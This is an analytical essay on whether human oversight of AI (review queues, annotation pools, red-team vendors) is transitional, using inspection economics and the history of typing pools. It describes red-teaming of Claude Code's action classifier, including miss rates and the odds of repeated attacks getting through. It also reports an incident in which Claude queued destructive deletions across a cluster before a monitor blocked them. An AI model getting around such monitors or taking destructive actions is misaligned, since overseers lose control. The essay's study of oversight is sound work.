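# Mistaking transitional AI oversight arrangements for permanent ones

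## Review queues, annotation pools and red-team vendors, and how to tell whether they are transitional

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes human oversight of AI as the ways people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. Companies now organise much of this work in three ways. In a review queue, AI outputs or proposed actions wait until a person approves, corrects or rejects them. An annotation pool is a large group of workers, usually contractors, who label data or grade model answers for training and evaluation. A red-team vendor is an outside firm that a developer pays to look for harmful or unsafe behaviour in an AI system.

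These arrangements mostly rely on central checking, in which a separate group checks work after it is produced. The alternative is checking at the source, where the producer or a check built into the tool prevents or catches errors as the work happens. Typing in large offices moved from central pools of typists to people's own desks, though the pools had looked like the natural way to organise the job for decades.

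### A proposed action waiting for approval

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which writes and runs software on a developer's machine. Anthropic says that in Manual mode, a session starts with read-only permission, so the agent can list and read files freely. Before it edits a file, runs a test or executes a command, it stops and shows the developer what it proposes. The developer can refuse, approve the action once, or allow that kind of action from then on.

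The prompt lets the developer stop a command that would delete something important or send private code elsewhere. It also guards against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. The check takes the developer's attention, and in an August 2026 version of its documentation, Anthropic made users responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before approval. The developer is therefore expected to slow down work they are also trying to finish, and Mitchell and colleagues object that this blurs the line between user and overseer.

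In other businesses, the reviewer checks actions that affect someone else. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a hypothetical agent at a lending company. The agent reads repayment histories, drafts reminders, and proposes that the company restructure a loan, freeze an account or send it to collection. A person reviews about 300 of these proposals a day, which leaves about a minute and a half for each in an eight-hour shift.

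For a case such as a wrongly frozen account, Darapaneni and colleagues divide the chain into prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. For each stage, they specify who is accountable and what evidence would show whether that party did it properly. The reviewer is accountable for whether they judged the case or approved it by reflex. Because the lender delegated the task to the agent, it remains accountable for the whole chain from recommendation to execution, even if a human signs off partway through. Darapaneni and colleagues present this as their own ethical synthesis, not as settled law.

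### A pair of answers sent to graders

An annotation pool judges a model's answers, usually before the next version of the model exists. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes an open dataset of human judgements collected in the usual way. Three to five annotators independently choose between two different models' answers to the same prompt and justify the choice in a sentence or two. For programming questions, they also check whether the code has enough comments and follows established style. For questions in languages other than English, they penalise an answer in the wrong language. The judgements are then used to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer and can score far more answers than people could read.

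These judgements are noisy. In a smaller study, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, and changing your mind about a personal preference is not an error, but the result helps explain why developers collect several opinions on each pair.

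Commercial pools are much larger. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI had hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations, then rating and critiquing the replies. The faults they look for include sycophancy (flattery or undue agreement) and replies in which the chatbot presents itself as a person. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) describes an internal document saying that other OpenAI projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Some of those contractors review the work of others, partly to catch people who let an AI do their grading.

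The developer pays, usually through an intermediary. Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* reproduces a Guardian report on thousands of raters who work for Google through GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi. One rater had to finish dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes.

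Developers can pass work down this chain more easily than responsibility. A contractor answers to the intermediary for the quality of the grading and can lose the job over it, but the developer decides what to train on and what to release. Responsibility for privacy is clearer in Europe, where the EU's top court ruled in 2025 that the duty to inform users lies with the company that collects their data, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*.

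### A model sent to an outside firm

Before Anthropic stopped asking most Claude Code users to approve individual actions, it had outsiders attack the planned replacement, auto mode. In auto mode, a second model, a classifier, checks actions before they run and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm.

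Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to find ones the classifier would miss. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks with recommendations. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo tested again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The classifier now caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

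The second round matters most, because a developer who sees every attack can patch each one without learning much about the next. But the 7% applies to attacks that Apollo built to defeat this classifier, and is not an estimate of how often the classifier fails in ordinary use.

The developer commissions this kind of work and remains responsible for the release, while the vendor is responsible only for how well it searched. Darapaneni and colleagues write that external audits generally gain independence but lose access, and that the field has no standard method or qualification. A buyer therefore has little basis for comparing two vendors' reports when neither found problems.

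### In, on and over the loop

Writers on oversight often describe it by where a person stands in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. Darapaneni and colleagues set out the usual three positions. A person in the loop approves each decision, which gives the strongest control but is slowest, and under heavy volume reviewers start rubber-stamping. A person on the loop watches the system run and intervenes when something looks wrong, which saves time but depends on vigilance that fades. A person over the loop sets the aims and reviews the totals, which works at any volume but reveals harm to individuals late.

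A hospital can use all three to oversee one tool. In an example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a radiologist overrides an AI system's reading of a patient's scan. A clinical safety officer watches for patterns the radiologist might never see in the false alarms and missed findings. A governance committee, which would never see the scan, limits the system to certain groups of patients.

Darapaneni and colleagues built a synthetic lending log and planted a bias in it to test whether an audit would find it. In the log, the agent guessed account holders' sex from their names and, at equal risk, proposed adverse action about 6 percentage points more often for accounts it took to be women's. The audit found the bias, which a reviewer checking the proposals one at a time would almost certainly have missed.

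Usage of these terms varies more than the scheme suggests. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) adds "human in command" for ultimate authority over a system and reserves "on the loop" for low-risk uses. Mitchell and colleagues count labelling data as being in the loop, which would include the annotation pool. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows Baum and Laux's stricter distinction, in which a person in the loop is a necessary part of producing the output, while a person on the loop stands outside the process and can correct it. On that view, only the person on the loop provides oversight in the full sense, and an approver who accepts everything provides none.

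Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would distrust the metaphor "human in the loop" altogether because it implies safety that may not have been demonstrated. Their complaint is fair, since the phrase places a person in the process without specifying what that person can see, how long they have or whether they ever stop anything.

*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eighteen senior practitioners in fields from banking to defence, conducted in March and April 2026. Nearly all agreed that having a human in the loop was the current default, and many expected a move to having a human on the loop. One consultant on undersea vehicles spoke of building confidence and then beginning to "incrementally release the human". The researchers chose interviewees for variety, not as a representative sample, and expectations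 are weak evidence about what will happen. But the interviews do show that many people running these arrangements regard them as provisional.

### Function and form

The function of an oversight arrangement (what it achieves, such as catching errors and misuse) can change independently of its form (who does the checking, where, and at what point in the work).

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can act without permission, and must ask before crossing the boundary. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a mode in which a separate reviewer agent handles those approvals instead of the user. This is an unusually clear case of changing only the reviewer, since the sandbox, the approval policy and the limits on files and network stay the same. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human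 oversight*, present the mode as an alternative to the two older choices, frequent interruption or no approval step at all.

The timing of human oversight can also change, with people doing their part earlier. In Claude Code's plan mode, a developer approves a plan before the agent edits anything. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) proposes something similar for testing agents before release, with experts designing the evaluation instead of reading every response. Parts of the annotation business have changed in the same way. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) that AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for good work in fields such as finance and advertising, where no automatic test exists.

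A transitional arrangement is a form of organization that suits an early stage of a technology and is replaced once people reorganize their work around that technology. A stable endpoint is one that persists after the technology and the surrounding work have matured. Both terms describe only the form, so calling a review queue transitional does not imply that its errors will stop mattering.

### Four observable tests

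Whether an arrangement is transitional should be something an outsider can check. Four observations do most of the work.

1. What share of the volume passes through people? In Codex, OpenAI reports, sessions with Auto-review stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than under manual approval. The share matters more than the headcount, since a pool can go on hiring while software takes over most of the grading.
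2. Does the group still exist as a separate unit, with its own staff, manager and budget? Contractors who review other contractors clearly form one. A developer answering prompts at a terminal never did.
3. Does anyone, or anything, still perform the function? The best measure is the catch rate, the share of real errors or dangerous actions that a checker stops, taken before and after the change.
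4. Over what period do the first three answers hold? A pilot, a hiring freeze or a cancelled contract can look like a reorganization for a few months.

No single observation shows whether an arrangement is transitional. If the share falls steeply but a small unit survives to deal with the hard cases, the likely endpoint is exception handling, in which people see only what an automated check or a front-line worker cannot settle. If the unit closes, the old form was transitional if the catch rate holds up for years, but if the catch rate collapses, the organization has lost a check. Sometimes the unit and its volume stay intact but the review stops working as a check because of approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with approving many mostly harmless items.

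The tests can only partly settle the case of Claude Code so far. Its earlier default was to ask for approval of every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), which introduced the automated check as a preview on 24 March 2026. Anthropic made it generally available on 10 July and began making it the default on several paid plans on 14 August. According to Anthropic's documentation, by November it was the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan, though organizations using the configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still started in Manual mode. The first test strongly suggests a transition. The fourth is still inconclusive because eight months is too short to tell whether the health-sector exception is temporary or permanent.

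### Two opposite errors

One error is to build rules and careers around a form of oversight that won't last. A bank in the study by Bosch and colleagues requires a human in the loop for all its AI systems. That may work well for a system that scores one application at a time. But Darapaneni and colleagues consider it inherently impossible for a person to approve every action of an agent that takes hundreds of small steps, so such a rule would either stop the bank from using the agent or lead reviewers to approve its actions with little thought. A rule that specified what share of errors must be caught, but not who must catch them, would stay useful for longer, provided that somebody measures that share.

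Careers are hard to revise when an oversight role turns out to be temporary. An organization running national digital infrastructure told Bosch and colleagues that it was creating "AI trainer" roles, but nobody knows how long such roles will last. 凤凰网 reports that a Mercor worker, given the pseudonym Katya, joined a project writing model answers and grading criteria and began to plan her rent around it. The project paused after two days, and the client's work never resumed. One cancelled contract does not prove that annotation is disappearing, but work this insecure is a poor basis for a career.

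The other error is to remove a check before its replacement works. Anthropic has kept manual approval as a fallback in Claude Code, which returns to it after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. In its documentation, Anthropic also warns against treating auto mode as a replacement for review on sensitive operations. Such a fallback depends on people who can still do the job. Mitchell and colleagues argue that prolonged reliance on automation erodes the skills that oversight needs, so an organization that removes its reviewers too early may not be able to restore the same standard of review later.

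An outdated rule wastes time and gives false comfort over years, but a missing check can lead to serious damage in one session. Inside Anthropic, Claude once tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs, and queued deletions that would have taken down hundreds of processors during training jobs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

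## Theory of when central checking pays

A company deciding whether to keep a check needs to know what the check costs and how much damage it prevents. Factories faced this decision long before AI, when they chose whether to inspect parts from suppliers. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician famous for his work on manufacturing quality, gave a rule for it in his book *Out of the Crisis*.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

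SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) defines the three quantities in the rule. The average share of incoming parts that are defective is p, the cost of inspecting one part is k1, and the cost of repairing the finished product when a defective part gets into it is k2. The repair cost includes taking the product apart, reassembling it and retesting it. The company should inspect every part if p is greater than k1/k2, and none if p is smaller.

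Inspecting a part costs k1 and, with probability p, avoids a repair costing k2, so it saves p × k2 on average. The company has to replace a bad part either way, so that cost cancels out. Every part comes from the same process and carries the same risk, so if inspecting one part is worthwhile, inspecting all of them is, and inspecting half is never the cheapest choice.

One of Deming's examples is a television maker that tested every integrated circuit it bought. A test cost 30 cents, a repair cost $30, and 0.015% of the circuits were bad, so each test avoided an average loss of less than half a cent. With 60 circuits in each set, the company wasted nearly $18 per television. Testing would have broken even at a defect rate of 1%. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for 25 cents or pay $500 to correct a mistake later. One transaction in a thousand contained a mistake,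 twice the break-even rate, so checking them all was cheapest.

Deming's rule still requires some checking. Even when it calls for "no inspection", the company must look at enough parts to know that the supplier's process is in statistical control, meaning that its defect rate stays within a stable range. The rule also assumes that the company tests the finished product before shipping it, and that a bad part will always make the product fail. The rule therefore determines where in the process to check, and the company runs a final test either way. Baudin (2012), in *Deming’s Point 3 of 14*, observes that manufacturers now widely accept Deming's advice to build quality in from the start, yet final inspection has never completely disappeared, even in car making.

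### A checker who misses things

Deming's rule is for an inspector who finds every bad part. A person approving an AI agent's proposals misses some bad ones, so the rule needs one more term, the catch rate d. A check then prevents a loss with probability p × d, and is worth making if p × d × k2 exceeds k1.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI system makes a mistake in 4% of its outputs and that each uncaught mistake costs $200. A person can check an output for $2 and catches half the mistakes. Each check then saves $4 on average (0.04 × 0.5 × $200), which is more than the $2 it costs.

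If an automated check that costs one cent runs before the human check and catches 80% of the mistakes, only 0.8% of outputs still contain one. The human check then saves $0.80 and costs $2, so it no longer pays, even though the reviewer is as good as before. If an escaped mistake costs $10,000, however, the same human check saves $40 and pays again.

The table gives the average cost per output, counting both the checks and the mistakes that escape them.

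| Arrangement | Escaped mistake costs $200 | Escaped mistake costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No check | $8.00 | $400.00 |
| Human check only | $6.00 | $202.00 |
| Automated check only | $1.61 | $80.01 |
| Automated check, then human check | $2.81 | $42.01 |

If each mistake costs $200, adding the automated check to the existing queue lowers a company's cost from $6.00 to $2.81, and the company may well be satisfied with that. Closing the queue would lower the cost to $1.61, but the company couldn't learn this by comparing its costs before and after it added the check.

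In this example, a human check used alone breaks even when an escaped mistake costs $100. If an automated check runs first, the human check breaks even only when an escaped mistake costs $500. For work between those two figures, adding a cheap automated check makes it uneconomic to have a person check every output. The automated check is worth running on every output as long as at least one in 16,000 contains a mistake.

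The rule predicts that a review queue will end suddenly instead of shrinking gradually, because once p × d × k2 for a kind of work drops below the cost of a review, every review of that work loses money. A company that can sort its outputs by risk would apply the rule to each class separately, and might keep reviewing large payments after it had stopped reviewing small ones.

### Where the arithmetic can go wrong

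All of this depends on knowing p, the AI system's error rate. That rate can change when the developer updates the model or when users bring it a new kind of work, and a company that stops checking no longer learns what the rate is. Without the automated check, the human check in the example breaks even at an error rate of 2%. A company that believes its rate is 1% would stop the human check, and if the true rate is 4%, it would lose $2 per output, or $200,000 a month on 100,000 outputs. Having a person check a random thousand of those outputs would cost $2,000 and turn up about 20 mistakes instead of the expected 5, which is enough to show the company that its estimate is wrong.

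The catch rate is no easier to guess. If approval fatigue lowers it from 50% to 10%, the original human check saves $0.80 instead of $4. It then costs more than it saves, even though the AI system hasn't changed. Experiments have measured catch rates for people and software, and their results are a better starting point than a manager's impression of how careful the reviewers are.

The example also assumes that the person and the software miss things independently, so the person still catches half of what gets past the software. But the remaining mistakes may be the ones that are hard for anyone to see. At $200 per mistake, this doesn't affect the decision, because even a perfect reviewer could save only $1.60 per output, less than the $2 the check costs. At $10,000 per mistake, the human check could be worth anything from nothing to $80 per output, depending on how many of the software's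 misses the person catches. The reviewer needs to catch only one in forty of them to justify the $2, but someone who relies on the same cues as the software might not manage even that.

Attackers make the formula even less accurate, because they look for whatever the checker misses and then try again. At the 7% miss rate that Apollo Research measured for Claude Code's strengthened classifier, an attacker with ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. The error rate also depends on the checking policy. People who learn that a company has stopped inspecting have more reason to send it something harmful, so occasional checks can be worthwhile as a deterrent even if they rarely find anything.

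Rare disasters are the hardest case. Suppose one output in ten million causes a loss of $100 million. That adds $10 to the average cost of an output, more than the $8 that all the ordinary mistakes cost in the $200 example. A random sample of 10,000 outputs would have about one chance in a thousand of including such a case, so a company could sample for years without learning how common these cases are or whether its reviewers would stop one. An average is also a poor guide to a loss that would bankrupt the company. Deming's k2 was the price of repairing a television, but a leak of an encryption key may be impossible to undo. These are good reasons to keep having a person check a few irreversible actions before they are taken, provided the person has time to understand them.

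### Sending only the exceptions to an expert

A company can avoid paying an expert to look at every case if its front-line workers can recognise the ones they cannot handle. The economist Luis Garicano modelled this arrangement in 2000 as a knowledge hierarchy, in which producers attempt every problem and experts handle only those the producers cannot solve.

Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, in *Inequality and the Organization of Knowledge*, give a compact version with one layer of producers and one of experts. In its simplest form, z is the share of problems that a producer can solve alone. The fraction of an expert's time that each question takes is h, and the expert spends that time whether or not they know the answer. Each producer meets one problem per period, so n producers send the expert n(1 − z) questions, which take up h × n × (1 − z) of the expert's time. The expert runs out of time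 when that product reaches 1. One expert can therefore support

n = 1/(h(1 − z))

producers. If each question takes a fifth of the expert's time (h = 0.2) and producers solve 90% of problems alone, one expert supports 50 of them. At 95%, the figure is 100, and at 99%, it is 500. Going from 90% to 99% sounds like a modest improvement in the producers, but it removes nine-tenths of the questions.

An AI agent may attempt many problems in the time a person takes to attempt one, so the model has to count a fast agent as several producers. It then predicts that a review queue will turn into exception handling, and that the number of experts per unit of work will keep falling as the AI improves. The total number of experts need not fall. If the volume of work grows tenfold while the share of exceptions falls to a tenth, the company needs as many experts as before. Some forecasters argue that verification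 will stay scarce for similar reasons.

A company can also use the improvement to give each remaining case more attention. If software could reliably settle 90% of the 300 daily proposals at the hypothetical lending company, its reviewer would have 16 minutes for each of the other 30 instead of a minute and a half.

The word "reliably" matters here. Garicano's producers ask for help because they know when they have failed. An AI system can be wrong without giving any sign of it, and then the expert never sees the case. The automated check in the earlier example catches 80% of the mistakes in a system with a 4% error rate. If it also flags 5% of the good outputs by mistake, and everything it flags goes to an expert, the expert receives 8% of all outputs and at h = 0.2 can support about 62 producers. Cutting the false alarms to 1% would raise that to 120. In both cases, 0.8% of outputs contain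 a mistake that nobody sees. One expert can thus cover nearly twice as much work with no improvement in safety, and a company that tracks only its staffing ratio would not find out that it is missing as many mistakes as before.

### When the AI is the producer, or the expert

Garicano's producers and experts were all people. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) allows AI to take either role. It can attempt problems and pass the ones it can't solve to a person, or be the expert that people consult. Every AI agent in the model has the same knowledge, and computing power is plentiful, so human time is the bottleneck.

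The results depend on how much knowledge the AI has. Basic AI has the knowledge of the people who used to do routine work. It takes over much of that work, and some of those people move up to solving exceptions. Advanced AI has the knowledge of the former experts, and the less knowledgeable of them go back to routine work. In both cases, the most knowledgeable people handle what the AI cannot solve, and nobody with less knowledge than the AI works as an expert.

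That last result weakens the case for a review queue staffed by generalists. In the model, they are no longer useful as experts once the AI knows more about the task than they do, and only a small group of specialists would remain. But the model is about solving problems, and checking can be easier than solving. A reviewer may notice that an agent is about to delete the wrong folder without being able to write the agent's code. Ide and Talamàs also assume that the AI's failures are visible and that it has no aims of its own, so their model leaves out two of the main reasons for watching it.

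Even specialists' position becomes less secure as the AI improves, because they solve a smaller share of the cases it refers to them. In this model, people who know more than the AI can solve everything it can solve and some further problems as well. An expert who can solve 95% of all problems, working behind an AI that solves 90%, succeeds with half of the cases they receive. If the AI improves to 94%, the same expert succeeds with only one in six, because the AI now solves the easier cases it used to refer.

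But people and AI systems are often good at different things. Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *The Turing Valley*, consider problems that require two kinds of knowledge, with the AI stronger in one and people stronger in the other. Nobody knows who can solve a problem until someone tries. In this model, when the AI goes first, the value of a person's time equals the probability that the person succeeds given that the AI has failed. The same kind of probability decided the $10,000 example, where the reviewer's value came only from catching mistakes the software had missed.

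Better AI can raise or lower the probability that a person solves a referred case. Suppose a person can solve 40 of 100 referrals and no one can yet solve the other 60. If the AI learns to solve 5 of the 40 and 30 of the 60, the person can solve 35 of the remaining 65, or 54%. If it instead learns to solve 20 of the 40 and 10 of the 60, the person can solve 20 of the remaining 70, or 29%. The first outcome requires that people cannot just finish what the AI has started. Ide and Talamàs show that when people can combine their knowledge perfectly with the AI's, progress in the AI's weaker area always lowers the value of human time, because the AI only takes over cases that the two would have solved together.

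A shrinking queue can therefore become more worth staffing. Researchers often measure the gap in performance between people working with AI and the AI alone, across all problems, but this can mislead. In the first outcome above, the gap narrows because people now solve 35 problems that the AI can't, down from 40, even though each hour of their time has become more productive. A company that judged its reviewers by the gap alone could close the queue just when their time had become more valuable.

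Neither model includes waiting. Ide and Talamàs acknowledge that theirs leaves out queueing and idle time, which occur because referrals reach small teams at random moments. In the simplest textbook queue, with one reviewer who is busy 90% of the time, a case takes on average ten times as long to come back as it does to review. A company can let its agents wait or pay for reviewers who are partly idle. Either way, a human check costs the company more than the reviewer's time, which strengthens the argument for settling more cases at the source.

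### Reducing the need for a central reviewer

In a 1974 article, "Organization Design: An Information Processing View", the American organization theorist Jay Galbraith argued that the more uncertain a task is, the more information people must exchange while doing it. When more exceptions reach the centre than it can handle, an organization can either reduce the need for that exchange or increase its capacity to handle it.

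One way to reduce the need for central checking is to create slack, such as longer deadlines or larger stocks, so that a problem in one place does not immediately spread. For an AI agent, slack could be a delay before a deletion becomes permanent, or a sandbox where mistakes do little harm. In Deming's terms, this lowers k2. The other way is to make tasks self-contained by giving a group everything it needs to finish a job. A software team with its own security specialist and automated tests has less reason to send AI-written code to a central queue.

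An organization can increase capacity by investing in information systems that serve the people at the centre. Software that summarises each case for a reviewer is one example, and it lowers Garicano's h. An organization can also encourage lateral relations, in which people who share a problem settle it without going through their superiors.

Galbraith's scheme predicts that an overloaded review queue will change, but how it changes depends on where the company spends its money. Better tools for reviewers would keep the queue in use longer, while reversible actions and self-contained teams would end its use sooner. He also warned that an organization that chooses none of these will get slack anyway, in the form of lower performance. In a review queue, that means proposals wait longer or reviewers approve them with less thought. The scheme doesn't include costs, so it can't predict which course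 a company will take.

### Why new machines go into old layouts

A cost model can show which arrangement is cheapest, but not how long a company will take to find it. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, argued in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990) that the delay can last for decades. According to History News Network's account of his argument, New York and London had power stations by 1881, yet an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

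Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how American factories switched to electric motors. Before the switch, a steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The first electric motors replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the new motors stood in the basement near the old engines, and one of them drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. Factories later adopted group drive, which gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. The shafts disappeared only with unit drive, which put a motor on each machine. Electric motors provided less than 5% of the power capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and about 78% in 1929.

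Factory owners had sensible reasons to go slowly. They already had the shafts and knew their faults, and installing a new motor meant changing only one end of the system. Unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, was also expensive to install. Each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load, so the motors together often needed five to seven times the capacity of a single motor driving the same machines.

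The early case for electricity also rested on a small benefit. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs. The larger gain came from rearranging the factory. Without shafts, owners could place machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead. Manufacturers often reported 20 to 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the faster growth of American manufacturing productivity after the First World War to this new kind of factory.

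By analogy, companies will first fit AI into the approval step they already have. OpenAI's Auto-review does this deliberately, replacing the person who approves an action but leaving the sandbox and the approval policy unchanged. The company in the worked example that keeps both checks and pays $2.81 per output is at a similar stage. On David's account, the larger gains will come later, when companies redesign the work so that fewer actions need approval. If so, the way review queues are organized today is weak evidence about what will replace them.

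The comparison has an important limit because the shafts only carried power, so removing them took away no safeguard, but a separate reviewer may be the only person in the process with no stake in finishing the job. Factory owners could also see their output rise after a change, whereas a company that removes a check sees the savings at once and may not discover the resulting errors until much later, if ever. David's case doesn't provide a timetable for AI either, because the pace varied enormously even among factories. Devine mentions a shoe factory in Maine that was still running its machines from a line shaft in 1962.

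## The typing pool and the word processing centre

Twice in the twentieth century, efficiency experts urged American companies to take typing away from individual secretaries and give it to a typing pool, a group of typists who work for the whole office from one room. The dictating machine prompted the first campaign, and the automatic typewriter the second. Companies were still opening the second kind of pool, the word processing centre, in the late 1970s. Over the following decade, most of the typing moved from these centres to the desks of people elsewhere in the office.

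### Dictating machines and the first pools

In the 1910s and 1920s, the scientific office management movement tried to apply Frederick Taylor's ideas to clerical work. Taylor wanted experts to study each factory job, work out the best way to do it and have workers follow that method exactly. His followers thought an office would run best if each clerk repeated one specialized task and earned a bonus for output.

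William Henry Leffingwell, a leader of the movement, thought the dictating machine could bring this about. A manager would speak onto a wax cylinder instead of calling in a secretary to take shorthand. Messenger boys would carry the cylinders to a central pool, where typists would transcribe one after another. The pool let a supervisor measure each typist's output and pay her accordingly. The machine didn't require a pool, since a secretary could have played the cylinders at her own desk.

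These pools never replaced the private secretary. *Word Processing* (1977), a two-part report in EDP Analyzer, a newsletter for computer managers, criticised offices for looking much as they had sixty years earlier and called the pairing of one manager with one secretary inefficient "yet sacred".

### Word processing as a way to organize people

Ulrich Steinhilper, who sold typewriters for IBM in Germany, recalled inventing the term "word processing" in the 1950s. He wanted his division to sound as important as the one that sold data processing. IBM paid him 25 marks through its suggestion scheme and told him the idea was too complicated to explain.

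The term "word processing" caught on in the United States after 1970, when the trade magazine *Administrative Management* began promoting it. It then meant moving typing and dictation out of the departments and into a centre where specialists did nothing else, and only later came to mean software. IBM used the label for almost everything its office division sold, including copiers.

Most of the early centres used IBM's MT/ST, an electric typewriter attached to a cabinet that recorded keystrokes on magnetic tape. To correct a mistake, the typist backspaced and typed over it. The machine could then type a clean copy at about 175 words a minute. In 1972, the MT/ST cost $7,875, and a version that stored text on magnetic cards cost $7,150. A Vydec machine that could show a full page on a screen cost $18,000 in 1977.

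At these prices, companies had good reason to share machines. EDP Analyzer cited an estimate that a private secretary spent only 20% of her time typing. If five secretaries each had an $8,000 machine, their company would have $40,000 of equipment idle for four-fifths of the day. One operator who typed all day could do the same work on a single machine. The secretaries who stayed in the departments would each handle filing, telephone calls and travel arrangements for several managers.

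In a short book published in 1974, Walter Kleinschrod, the editor of *Administrative Management*, suggested that a properly supervised centre might speed up typing by 500 to 1,000%. He recommended the same time studies and work standards that factories used. In March 1977, *EDP Analyzer* reported a more modest claim, that typists in supervised, specialized groups were usually twice as productive as ordinary secretaries, whatever equipment they used. If so, much of the gain came from fewer interruptions and did not require the costly machine.

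The machines also did less than their makers promised. Typists were supposed to be able to type at rough-draft speed and fix the errors later, but EDP Analyzer pointed out that they had to enter editing codes along with the text, which slowed them down, and that the basic models could handle only small corrections.

### An unhappy operator and two centres

IBM told reporters that the centres would free women from the drudgery of secretarial work and pay them better. But an operator from Evanston, Illinois, who signed herself "D.W.", wrote to the magazine *Business Automation* in 1972 that she and her colleagues worked in a noisy, cramped space facing a wall. She earned the lowest salary in the office and had little contact with people outside the centre, who regarded the operators as "part of the machines". Two-thirds of the staff had left within a year. She wrote that the job needed people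 who could type and spell well without getting bored, and that she rarely met any.

One letter can't show how common such conditions were. But Coast Federal Savings, a savings and loan company in Los Angeles, reported almost no staff turnover. It planned its centre with IBM and opened it in April 1974 with five magnetic-card typewriters and a telephone dictation system. The centre began with letters about savings accounts and added other departments one by one. Dictation sent in by one o'clock came back typed the same day, and later work came back by noon the next day.

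The company had expected to break even in the first year but estimated that it saved about $77,000. It also organized the work to avoid much of what D.W. complained about. Typists rotated through different kinds of document, spent one day a week away from dictation, and took turns delivering finished work so that they met the people they typed for. The supervisor accepted only jobs that suited the machines. Coast Federal had good reason to consider the centre a success, and by 1976 the centre had nine machines and eight typists.

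Jewel Companies, a Chicago retailer, had a harder time. In late 1972, its head office had 34 secretaries for 83 "principals", the trade's word for people who wrote letters and reports. Many of the secretaries disliked the plan for a centre, so Jewel offered a transfer to anyone who wanted to keep working for one manager. The centre opened in February 1973 with 12 typists. According to EDP Analyzer, work came back too slowly, the secretaries who stayed in the departments had a "horrendous" amount of paperwork, and the two groups got on badly.

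Jewel first tried to solve this by specializing further, with one secretary filing for several principals and another answering their telephones. That failed because no secretary knew everything a principal was working on. Jewel then formed small teams, each with its own typewriter and assigned to particular principals. By 1977, the company had 31 secretaries, a coordinator and two supervisors for 110 principals. The number of principals per secretary had risen from 2.4 to 3.5. But with the coordinator and supervisors included, the new arrangement again employed 34 people. They served about a third more principals than before, a far smaller gain than Kleinschrod had promised.

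The centres spread despite such troubles. EDP Analyzer cited an estimate of 2,500 centres in the United States in late 1974 and a forecast of 35,000 by 1978. But companies had already begun to loosen the original design, some by putting small centres inside departments and others by sending the centre only certain jobs, such as reports of more than ten pages. In 1975, an IBM vice president admitted to *Business Week* that the company had pushed centralization on firms it might not suit. Still, the machines cost too much to give to every secretary, so centres remained the usual place to put them.

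### How typing left the centre

During the 1970s, microprocessors, memory chips and floppy disks made computerized typing much cheaper. Companies first used the technology to improve their centres, replacing automatic typewriters with screen-based systems from firms such as Wang Laboratories. In late 1981, these dedicated word processors still cost between $6,000 and $16,000.

Personal computers cost less than dedicated word processors but were poor substitutes. A standard Apple II showed only 40 characters on a line and had no lower-case letters, and a printer good enough for business letters cost $3,000 to $5,000. A manager comparing the two in 1980 could reasonably have concluded that personal computers would not replace the centre's machines. IBM's personal computer, launched in 1981, gave software writers a standard screen and keyboard. Some of the most successful programs closely imitated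 the dedicated machines. By the mid-1980s, many companies preferred personal computers.

The main argument for sharing a machine disappeared once machines were cheap enough to leave idle. At $8,000 each, giving five secretaries their own machines cost $32,000 more than having them share one. At a hypothetical price of $1,000, the difference would be $4,000. To save that amount by sharing, the company would still have to carry drafts to and from the centre, explain corrections to someone who didn't know the subject, and wait until the next day for the result.

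Editing moved first to department secretaries, who already knew the work, and increasingly to the managers and professionals who wrote the documents. Email sped up this second move because people typed their own messages, with no separate typing stage. Typing also lost its reputation as low-status work that managers shouldn't do.

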